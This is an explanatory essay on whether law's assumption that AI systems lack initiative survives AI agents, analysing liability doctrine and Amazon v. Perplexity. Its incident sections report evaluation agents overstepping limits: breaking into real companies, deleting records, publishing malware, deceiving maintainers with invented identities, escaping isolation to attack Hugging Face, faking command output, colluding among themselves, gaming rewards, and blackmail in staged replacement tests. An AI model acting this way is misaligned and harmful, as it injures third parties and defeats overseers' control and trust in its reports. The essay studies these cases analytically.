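# The legal premise that AI has no initiative, and how AI agents strain it

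## What it means to say that a machine has no initiative

Courts have long treated computers as tools. When a program sends a payment, publishes a false statement or rejects a benefit claim, judges ask who built it, who put it into service and who was using it, and they attribute its actions to one of those people or companies. This approach assumes that whatever a computer system does is the act of some person or carries out some person's intention, though few lawyers had reason to say so while software was simple. This assumption, referred to here as the tool premise, rules out machine initiative, meaning a gap between what people directed a system to do and what it did by its own selection.

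A standing order at a bank fits the premise that a machine has no initiative. The customer fixes the amount, the payee and the date, and the program moves the money on that date each month. If the payee has closed the account, the program responds as its programmers specified in advance. With an AI agent, the customer decides less. *AI and the Law* (2025), by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of an agent that plans and books a holiday. The customer states a goal and perhaps a budget. The agent breaks the goal into steps, picks a destination, searches for rooms, buys tickets through a web browser and draws up an itinerary. It may also haggle over the room price with the hotel's own agent. The customer gets a holiday, but no person chose the particular flight or hotel.

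### How a language model becomes an agent

In older, rule-based software, developers write the rules that turn an input into an output, so the same input gives the same output. A language model is a very large mathematical function that developers fit to huge amounts of text instead of writing its rules, and the specialists who trained it often cannot explain why it produced a particular answer. By itself it produces only text. It becomes an agent when somebody connects it to software that acts on that text.

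*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, divides an AI agent into four parts: the model; a harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails the model works under; tools, such as email or an expenses system; and an environment, meaning the files, websites and systems within reach. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, uses "harness" more broadly, for all the software between the model's output and any outside effect. The harness gives the model the goal and the available tools, and the model writes out a proposed action. The harness carries out the action, blocks it or holds it for human approval, then returns the result to the model as new text, and the model proposes the next action. This loop runs until the agent finishes the task or stops to ask a question.

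Anthropic illustrates this with an agent handling travel receipts. When the expenses system flags a hotel charge for exceeding a nightly cap, the agent may recognize that it does not know the cap and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. No programmer scripted that step. In the "agentic workflows" of 2023 and 2024, which Liu contrasts with agents proper, developers scripted when the program called the model and what happened to each answer. Calling a product an "agent" therefore does little to establish whether a programmer or the model chooses its next step.

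Three roles recur in the law. The developer trains the model or builds the system, the deployer puts it into service, and the user gives it a task. One company can fill all three roles, or many can share them. *AI and the Law* gives a medical example in which a healthcare provider hires a contractor, which adapts a general-purpose model from a second company, using data from a third and surrounding software from a fourth. Each of them can affect what the system does. Liu reports that wrapping GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, in an iterative loop raised its score on a coding test from 48.1% to 95.1%. People who had no part in training a model can therefore change its behavior a great deal.

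### Lovelace's note and Turing's reply

Ada Lovelace gave a famous early statement of the tool premise in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." She meant that people specify the operations, including what to do if a stated contingency arises, and the machine carries them out. People don't need to know the answers in advance. In an earlier note, she explained that they could give the engine a formula that nobody had ever worked out, as long as they knew the series of operations to go through.

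Turing (1950) listed "have initiative" among the things people say no machine will ever do, along with falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought people said this because they had seen thousands of machines, each built for a narrow purpose, and wrongly concluded that all machines must be as limited. He also made two replies to Lovelace, one weak and one strong.

Turing's weak reply was that machines often took him by surprise. He partly undercut it himself, since he blamed most of the surprises on his own hurried calculations and expected critics to say that the creative act was his. Surprise is also a poor test of initiative, because a program can be unpredictable even when its author specified every step. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict new replies from earlier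 ones.

Turing's strong reply to Lovelace concerned machines that learn. He proposed writing a simple "child" program and educating it, partly by rewards and punishments. The machine's teacher, he wrote, "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict its behaviour. In ordinary computing, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. The teacher of a learning machine has no such picture, so nobody fits Lovelace's description of a person who knows how to order the steps. Language models are learning machines in this sense. But the teacher's ignorance does not show that the machine went beyond its orders, because a pupil can do exactly what the teacher asked by a method the teacher cannot follow.

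### Three claims behind the word "tool"

Lawyers who call AI a tool may be making a claim about status, fact or policy, and these are easy to confuse.

The status claim is that an AI system is not a legal person. A legal person is anything the courts recognise as able to own property, make contracts, owe duties, and sue or be sued in its own name. Humans and companies qualify, and some legal systems have extended a form of personality to Indian temples and a New Zealand river. AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. Legislators could change this. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that conferring personality on an agent may sometimes be prudent, because nobody can find a responsible human when the owner hides behind anonymous shell companies or dies while the agent keeps running. The objections in *AI and the Law* are practical. Developers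 could use the artificial person to shield themselves from liability, and a claim against it would achieve nothing unless someone had arranged for it to hold assets.

The factual claim is that every output can be traced to a human intention. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) find that the law of authorship, invention and liability rests on a similar assumption, often unstated, that a work or a harmful act can be traced to a human agent. Such a claim may be true of one event and false of the next. Its defenders can reply that somebody trained the agent and somebody switched it on, so every act goes back to a human decision. That is correct but does not help them much, because a decision that made an act possible is different from an intention that the act carried out. Every dog bite, for example, goes back to somebody's decision to keep a dog, but that does not mean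 the owner intended the bite.

The policy claim is that some person should answer for every output. To apply this claim, courts need attribution, the legal step of treating an act, a statement or a state of mind as a person's own. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) divides attribution into questions about each act of an agent, including which legal person the agent acts for, whether that person has the authority and capacity to do the act, and who is liable for any loss. Liability has two main forms. In negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to show carelessness, so a producer may have to pay for an injury from a defective product no matter how careful the producer was.

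The status and policy claims can both be true even if the factual claim is false. Mukherjee and Chang compare AI to straying animals, an old example of this. A cow is not a legal person, and its owner never intended it to eat the neighbour's corn, but the owner still pays. Mukherjee and Chang also mention companies, but a company is a legal person, so that comparison shows only that the law does not always require a will of the ordinary kind.

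English law has a closer case in the non-delegable duty, whose holder remains liable even after handing the work to someone else. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers, judges and academics, discussed such duties in its legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026). Hospitals owe their patients a duty of this kind. According to *AI and liability* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce thinks a hospital is likely to be liable if an AI causes the harm the hospital had to guard against, even if the hospital was not negligent in allowing the AI's use. The hospital could therefore be liable without anyone having intended the harm.

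Legal status can also get in the way of policy. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's wrongs, meaning that it is liable even if it did nothing wrong itself. The taskforce concluded that the deployer of an AI agent is not in the same position, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable in the first place.

English law therefore accepts the policy claim to a degree. *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Freshfields, quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons, also a law firm, take the statement to mean that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. The exception matters because strict product liability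 probably covers AI mainly when it is part of a physical product. Otherwise, if nobody is at fault, the victim bears the loss. The statement does not bind any court. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* adds that people also cause plenty of harm for which nobody is liable, so a gap in liability is a reason for reform only if it defeats the purpose of imposing liability.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI & liability* (2026), the taskforce's January 2026 draft defined AI as autonomous technology with unpredictable output, opaque reasoning and limited user control, but also said that in many cases AI would "simply be considered a tool of those who exercise relevant control over it". This is sound as a statement about status and policy, but as a statement of fact it covers only the occasions when the system did what its controllers wanted. The difference matters wherever a legal rule depends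 on someone's state of mind. A claim in deceit, for instance, requires a developer or user who intended the false output or was reckless about its truth, and a policy of finding someone to pay does not establish that anyone had that state of mind.

### Four degrees of initiative

Whether the factual claim holds depends on how much the agent chose for itself. One example is a shopping agent, the kind of product over which Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity. Suppose an office manager uses one to buy coffee, and its deployer has forbidden it to open new customer accounts.

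At the lowest degree, the agent *carries out a specified act*. The manager tells it to buy two bags of a named brand from a named shop at £12 each, on the company card. The agent finds the page, fills in the form and pays. It still chooses trivial details, such as which field to fill in first, but the manager has decided everything that anyone would care about. The tool premise therefore fits this case as it fits the standing order.

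Next, the agent *chooses permitted means to a given goal*. The manager asks it to keep the office in coffee for under £50 a month. The agent picks the brand, the shop and the day, and changes supplier when prices rise. Customers pay for this degree of initiative. Nobody intended the purchase of a particular coffee on a particular day, but the manager intended and authorised purchases of that kind, so the factual claim still holds in a weaker form. Mukherjee and Chang similarly describe research agents as having agency over the means but not the ends.

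In the next case, the agent *uses forbidden means to a given goal*. Prices go up, and the agent keeps the coffee order within budget by opening an account under an invented name to claim one shop's first-order discount. The manager set the goal, but the deployer had ruled out the act. This is model-initiated conduct, meaning an act that no developer, deployer, user or outsider instructed and that lay outside the authority given. Liu lists continuing past explicit approval boundaries among the known risks of agents. *AI and the Law* describes tests in which a developer set 16 models to work in a fictitious company, then announced that they would be replaced or that the company's objectives had changed. Some blackmailed fictional executives or leaked secrets, even when expressly told not to. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* mentions an incident outside such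 staged settings, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 without direct human instruction.

At the highest degree, the agent *pursues a goal nobody gave*. It rents a server on the company card and runs a program there that has nothing to do with coffee. No person chose the end or the means, so the factual claim fails completely. Mukherjee and Chang would probably call this hypothetical, since they describe present systems as working under goals and constraints that a human sets. But they also imagine an agent that, while writing a report on climate policy, shifts its subject from the costs of cutting emissions to the ethics of adaptation. An agent's ends can change while it is choosing means, so the boundary between the two is less sharp than their description suggests.

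Sorting a real act into one of these degrees requires knowing more than what the agent did. If the agent had rented the server to watch coffee prices, it would have been pursuing the manager's goal by unauthorised means, but the card statement would look the same.

An agent can also appear to show initiative when it follows an outsider's instructions or malfunctions. If a shop's web page contains hidden instructions for agents to buy gift cards, and the agent buys them, the purchase is outside its authority, but an outsider instructed it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the connection drops and the agent places the same order twice, a common failure in long-running agents, it has malfunctioned without selecting anything new.

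Model-initiated conduct can also be welcome. An agent that, without authority, cancels an obviously fraudulent order on the company's account may have done just what the manager would have wanted. Misaligned autonomy covers only model-initiated conduct that goes against what the responsible people wanted, as with the account in the invented name.

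## Cases in which AI agents went beyond their instructions

In the summer of 2026, three organisations discovered that AI agents they were testing had attacked systems and people outside the tests. OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests, and on 30 July it reported three break-ins by Claude models. Meanwhile, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had caught an agent trying to get malicious code into a real software project.

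All of these agents were taking cybersecurity tests. In a common type, called capture the flag, the agent has to break into a computer set up for the purpose and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. People had therefore told every agent to attack something, and an attack was model-initiated only if it exceeded the limits on that instruction. Anthropic had set almost no limits, AISI had left its limits implicit, and OpenAI had stated its limits explicitly.

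### Anthropic: real companies in a supposed simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers six test runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The prompt put no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, and said that Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic ran them without the filters and monitoring that protect its public products.

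In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company of the same name online. It took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, it also deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning trace (the text it produces while working towards an action) that the company's systems were real. This never led it to stop, and in two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

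In a different test, Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, the public registry where programmers get most Python software. The model needed an email address to open an account, and it tried several ways of getting money for a phone number before it settled on a free email provider. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. PyPI's security software then removed the package.

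Early in that run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged them.

The last of the three models, an unreleased research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after it worked out that the company was real and unconnected to the exercise.

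Anthropic did not notice these runs until late July, although the earliest dated from April. It found them by searching 141,006 records of past tests. The two victims it managed to reach had not detected anything. In August it found a fourth case, from January.

These runs are hard to place on the four degrees of initiative. Anthropic saw no evidence of "a model pursuing a goal of its own" and reached the same conclusion in its later assessment, so the highest degree does not apply. That leaves permitted means and forbidden means. The statement that there was no internet access described Claude's surroundings and did not forbid anything. An agent that believed it and attacked whatever it could reach was mistaken about its target, as the office manager's coffee agent would be if it ordered from the wrong one of two shops with the same name.

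Mistaking a real company for a made-up one cannot excuse what a model did after writing that its target was real. Anthropic could authorise an attack on a made-up company, but not on a real one belonging to someone else. Opus 4.7 therefore went from using permitted means to using forbidden ones partway through its runs. How to judge the Mythos 5 run depends on what the model believed was real. In July Anthropic attributed the run mainly to a false belief, but it has since concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and its conduct reckless.

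### The AI Security Institute: false identities on the open internet

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models had to solve a hacking challenge on simulated company networks in 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, which they could use to download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. Nobody told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI explains that it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which teaches them to behave as people want, needed this instruction.

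AISI counted 19 actions that it had not authorized, spread across ten of the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took two of them in a single run. Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, and most of those 17 actions came from one long effort by a single agent.

That agent searched the internet for words from its task and found an open-source project, whose code anyone may read and offer to change. According to the technical report that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduces in part, the agent seems to have wrongly thought that the project was connected with the challenge. It proposed a change containing malicious code. It also researched the project's maintainers, the volunteers or employees who decide whether to accept such changes, and invented people to pressure them. One false account proposed the change and another vouched for it. When a member of the public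 warned that the code was malware, the first account denied it. The agent delayed the second account's supporting comment by a few minutes so that the two accounts would look independent. It also emailed maintainers under invented names and edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

A human maintainer refused the change. AISI learned of the incident separately, when its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. It shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no real-world harm from the incident, although the agent briefly had access to an isolated machine on which the suspicious member of the public had opened the code. AISI adds that in several cases the agent came close to succeeding, and the outcome depended on people being watchful.

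This was a case of pursuing an assigned goal by implicitly forbidden means. AISI had permitted internet access and had written no rule against deceit. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under those conditions. He may be right, but predictable conduct can still be unauthorised. Permission to use the internet does not include permission to deceive people on it, just as a clerk who is given a telephone is not thereby authorised to impersonate strangers.

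A better argument that AISI invited the conduct is that it had misconfigured the prompt in some runs, and the agent wrongly inferred that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. An agent in that position must either fail or break a rule, and its instructions do not make clear which its operators would prefer. But this cannot explain all of the behaviour, because in other runs an agent acted the same way even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

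### OpenAI: the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents had the clearest limits. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack on it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the instructions limited each agent to the flaw named in its task and included a warning that it would fail if it used another route. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they could install ordinary software from an internal package library.

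Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report, OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of them. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another after finding a way to communicate.

In May, during training, some of OpenAI's agents could not reach a file they needed and began leaving notes for each other in the package library. By 26 May some had used the library to get onto the internet. An internal team saw some of this. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the library. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI cleared the messages, closed the weakness the agents had used and thought it had fixed the problem. OpenAI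 restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again by a different method.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them used the new message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. It also found that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Nearly all the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 11 and 13 July, the attackers ran their own commands on Hugging Face's live systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered four accounts on other services, using login details that other people had left exposed online. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to the news site The Decoder.

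Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. It contained the attack, contacted the FBI and made a public announcement on 16 July. Willison notes that it did not yet know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI learned from an alert that agents were breaking into its own research systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and on 20 July the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

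These agents used forbidden means, and many recognised it. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," referring to Hugging Face's systems. Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back, including one that declined to join what it called malicious activity. Another, using a server the agents had broken into, asked on the message board whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, and a different agent vetoed the email as social engineering. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

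OpenAI first said the models were trying to get the answers to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information about the automatic scorer. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks without accessing Hugging Face at all.

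Agents also tampered with their own records because they feared this imaginary check. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had faked the result of at least one command, though as far as METR could tell, they did so only in small trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs.

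### Whether any agent pursued a goal nobody gave it

In all of these attacks, the agents were still trying to pass a test that people had set. The most likely exception is the help that OpenAI's agents gave one another. METR found that agents freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. Some also volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs, so that the others would learn something about the scorer or the test machines. One agent took a leading part in organising this work, sending out hundreds of assignments and appointing recruiters, who looked for agents with little of their computing budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. Another agent wrote "Sacrifice rational" when it agreed, after hesitating, to end its run for an experiment even though it still had a very large budget.

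No person had asked for this. OpenAI had given each agent one task and meant it to work alone. An agent that abandons its task to benefit others is no longer pursuing the goal it was given, even by forbidden means.

The example is less striking because many of the volunteers thought they were giving up very little. They believed their own tasks were already lost, since they expected the scorer to disqualify them for having seen the flag too early. Helping was also seldom the main reason for joining the attack. METR had AI agents label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, allowing several motives per agent. They labeled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully.

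The help also served a larger aim that people had supplied. OpenAI wanted agents to pass ExploitGym tasks, and the group was looking for a way to pass all of them. Each agent had its own instructions and its own run, so it is more accurate to say that some agents took up a goal nobody had given them than that a single system used forbidden means to reach its assigned goal. Even so, these agents went only a small step beyond the assigned goal. Nothing in the records resembles the coffee agent that rents a server for a purpose unconnected with coffee.

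About a quarter of the 100 agents in METR's sample apparently joined the attack because another agent assigned them to it or as part of a division of labour. Their conduct might look more like prompt injection than initiative, but the assignments did not originate with a person. The message board the agents used began when one agent decided that its task was impossible and, on its own initiative, posted a request for ideas. An assignment from another agent can explain why an individual agent joined, but it does not mean that a person instructed the group's conduct. AISI saw a smaller case, in which an agent left public offers of collaboration on the internet and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

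A defender of the tool premise could look for the missing instruction in training. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it thinks the habit spread from there to improvised channels. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exceeding their limits. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the website had no such function. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time from there, and received a reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

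This explains much of the conduct, and it may matter a good deal to whether OpenAI was careless. But a reward is not an instruction. A teacher who unknowingly praises copied homework encourages copying without asking for it.

### How far the test conditions explain the conduct

The tests differed from ordinary use in ways that make the models' conduct harder to interpret. The developers' filters, which block dangerous requests and replies, were off in every case. Their absence helps explain why attacks got through but explains little about why the models attempted them. OpenAI's case is less clear because the company describes its models as having "reduced cyber refusals", which concerns what a model will do.

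Written instructions also made a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its coding product, Codex. In preliminary experiments, this setup could reduce the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level. Deployers may therefore have considerable control over how often agents do this. But a deployer who leaves out such instructions has not necessarily directed the agent to attack.

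The agents in the AISI and Anthropic cases already had internet access, which AISI had provided and Anthropic had left open by accident. OpenAI's agents had to defeat the controls that kept them offline, so their behavior is harder to attribute to the test conditions.

Doubt about whether the models knew their targets were real matters more, because it can change where a case belongs on the scale. If Mythos 5 thought the software maintainer was a character in AISI's exercise, it could have regarded lying to him as a permitted move in a hacking game. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and calls its evidence so far mixed. There is less doubt about the attack on Hugging Face, since agents wrote that the company's systems were outside their task. But METR had too many records to read by hand, so it gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of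 the two models in the attack. This weakens the evidence, because METR found that Sol would often adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose records it was reading.

The counts do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. Anthropic's first search found six runs in 141,006, and AISI found ten in 122, but the tests differed in tasks, models and internet access. AISI has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is there.

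## Who acts when an agent uses a computer

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once, so a court could attribute the break-in to only one company. With a commercial agent, the developer and the user are usually different parties, and either might count as the one who accessed a computer the agent used. The choice matters under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US federal law against hacking, which applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. According to *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, no court had considered how the Act applies to AI agents until Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping assistant.

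### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Like Google Chrome, it runs on the user's own machine, but it also has an optional AI agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon.com, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The Assistant can also work inside the user's password-protected Amazon account.

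Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that the company's AI products could not enter Amazon's store, and repeated this afterwards. Perplexity still chose not to have the Assistant identify itself. Browsers send each website a line of text, the user-agent string, that names the software in use. A string naming the Assistant would have let Amazon block it. Amazon ordered Perplexity to "stop disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser" in its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter of 31 October, and sued within days. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025) quotes the complaint, in which Amazon called Perplexity an intruder and said it made no difference that the trespass involved "code rather than a lockpick".

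In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case, although she had indicated that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Her order banned the agent from Amazon.com and required Perplexity to destroy the data Comet had obtained, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The ban never took effect, because Chesney delayed it for a week so that Perplexity could seek a longer pause. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals had suspended the ban during the appeal.

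Chesney had some support from an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks on one page. With its users' consent, it caused promotional messages to go out through Facebook, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held it liable under the Act because the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own. Amazon had likewise told a company to stay out that was relying on its customers' permission.

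### How the appeals court arrived at the user

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Judge Milan Smith, writing for a three-judge panel, held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so he did not need to decide whether it had permission (Smith, 2026).

Smith began with the wording of the Act, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. "Whoever" means a person, and the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not do the accessing itself. Smith then considered whether Perplexity had used it to access Amazon. Following the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), he took "access" to mean entering a computer system or a part of one, and he asked whose machine had entered Amazon's system.

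For the technical answer, Smith quoted *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. When a user visits a page on Amazon.com, the browser on the user's computer requests the page from Amazon's server and displays it. The Assistant analyses the displayed page and, if necessary, sends information to Perplexity's servers, which never contact Amazon's directly. In Smith's view, Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. He concluded that the user accesses Amazon and the Assistant helps carry out "specific acts" there.

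Smith found further support in the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's claim was civil, but the same statutory words also define a crime and must mean the same thing in both kinds of case. If Perplexity's access to Amazon was illegal, prosecutors might treat the customers who had switched on the Assistant as accomplices, which Smith thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted.

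Calling the Assistant a tool does not settle whether the user acted, as Perplexity argued, or Perplexity did, as Amazon argued. Amazon never claimed that the Assistant was a person. It argued that the Assistant was Perplexity's tool, because Perplexity's servers directed it. The status claim about AI, that it is a tool and not a person, is correct, but it rules out only the Assistant itself as the one who acted.

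Smith also noted, in setting out the facts, that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". This too is compatible with either result, because he described the Assistant as relying on both direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers. The deciding fact was that Amazon's servers communicated with a browser on the customer's machine, not directly with Perplexity.

### Which parts would apply to another agent

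Some of this reasoning is about the statute and would apply to any AI agent. "Whoever" means a person, software is not a person unless legislators make it one, and "access" means entry. (The definition of "whoever" that Smith cited actually belongs to the federal firearms laws, but the ordinary dictionary he also cited supports the same reading.) The rest is about Comet as the parties described it in 2026. The browser ran on the user's machine, Perplexity's servers only sent it instructions, and the user had given the Assistant a task on Amazon.com. So another court could accept Smith's whole reading of the statute and still rule against the developer of a different product.

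Smith invited this reading. He wrote that the panel was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and that its holding covered only "access" under the Act on the record before it. He left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that meant Perplexity itself gained access. He also left open whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims" (claims for civil wrongs such as negligence or trespass). He made no final finding about access, because judges hearing an appeal from a preliminary injunction estimate who is likely to win.

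The ruling is least convincing on Amazon's second claim, under California's computer-crime law. That law covers a person who accesses a computer and also one who "causes" it "to be accessed", and its definition of access includes causing input to a computer's functions. Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions for navigating the store, which sounds like causing input. Smith replied in one paragraph that the question was still who accessed the computer or caused the access, and that this was the user. He did not explain why Perplexity could not have caused it as well. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, a guest post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the state law is broader but welcomes the outcome. He calls Chesney's order "a shockingly poor effort".

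### The borrowed key and the hired assistant

Judge Eric Tung, who joined the ruling, had put Amazon's case well at the hearing in June. According to the investment site Stockopedia, he suggested that one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes into Amazon's computers, and said that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy. The Ninth Circuit had used a similar one in *Power Ventures*. Somebody borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box, with permission, but arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank can still turn the visitor away because it controls the building, even though the friend owns the jewellery in the box.

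Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at the checkout. But Safari does not decide what to click next, and Amazon fairly pointed out that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper". A retailer whose accounts hold payment details has good reason to want to know when such software is using them, and to be able to refuse it. Amazon's evidence of harm, however, was thin. It submitted declarations that the Assistant "may not" choose the best price or delivery method. Only one of the security risks its expert listed involved a shopping website, which was not Amazon's. Amazon had also launched its own AI agents in 2025, so security was probably not its only reason for wanting to keep a rival's agent out.

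The digital-rights groups were more worried about the law than about Perplexity. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, filed their own brief. In *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, the institute says they urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the hacking laws. The argument for their position is strong. Ad blockers, password managers and screen readers also act inside a user's browser, and some website owners would like to get rid of them. If a company breaks the hacking laws whenever its software does something in a customer's browser that the website has forbidden, then a website can expose the makers of ordinary software to criminal liability just by sending them a letter.

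This is a good reason to read a criminal statute narrowly, but it does little to show that the user performed the act. The rule of lenity gives defendants the benefit of the doubt about what a criminal law means, and a court could apply it to Perplexity without saying that the customer did everything the Assistant did.

Perplexity's own accounts of the Assistant are hard to reconcile. In court it called the Assistant "mere computer software that has no 'intent' apart from what the user directs". In public, as the trade site Customer Experience Dive reported, it accused Amazon of denying that people may hire help and have "an assistant or an employee" act for them. If a customer hired a person from an agency to shop on the customer's laptop, that person would be the one entering Amazon's site, even though the traffic came from the customer's machine. A court could then ask what the customer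 had authorised and whether the agency was responsible for its worker. When software does the shopping, there is no such person to consider, and any choice the Assistant made itself becomes the user's by default.

### Moving the browser to the developer's servers

Small changes to the facts would remove some of the support for Smith's conclusion. Suppose first that Perplexity ran the browser in its own data centre and streamed the display to the customer, while the customer's request and the model's choices stayed the same. Perplexity's machines would then request pages from Amazon, so the finding that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's would be false, and the case would look much more like *Power Ventures*. Perplexity could reasonably reply that the customer is operating a rented computer remotely, as many office workers do, but it would then be relying on the customer's direction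 of the browser and no longer on which machines contact Amazon.

The browser's location is a reasonable consideration in a law against entering computers, but it is unrelated to initiative, because an agent selects just as much for itself wherever its developer runs it. A developer can also choose the location with the law in mind.

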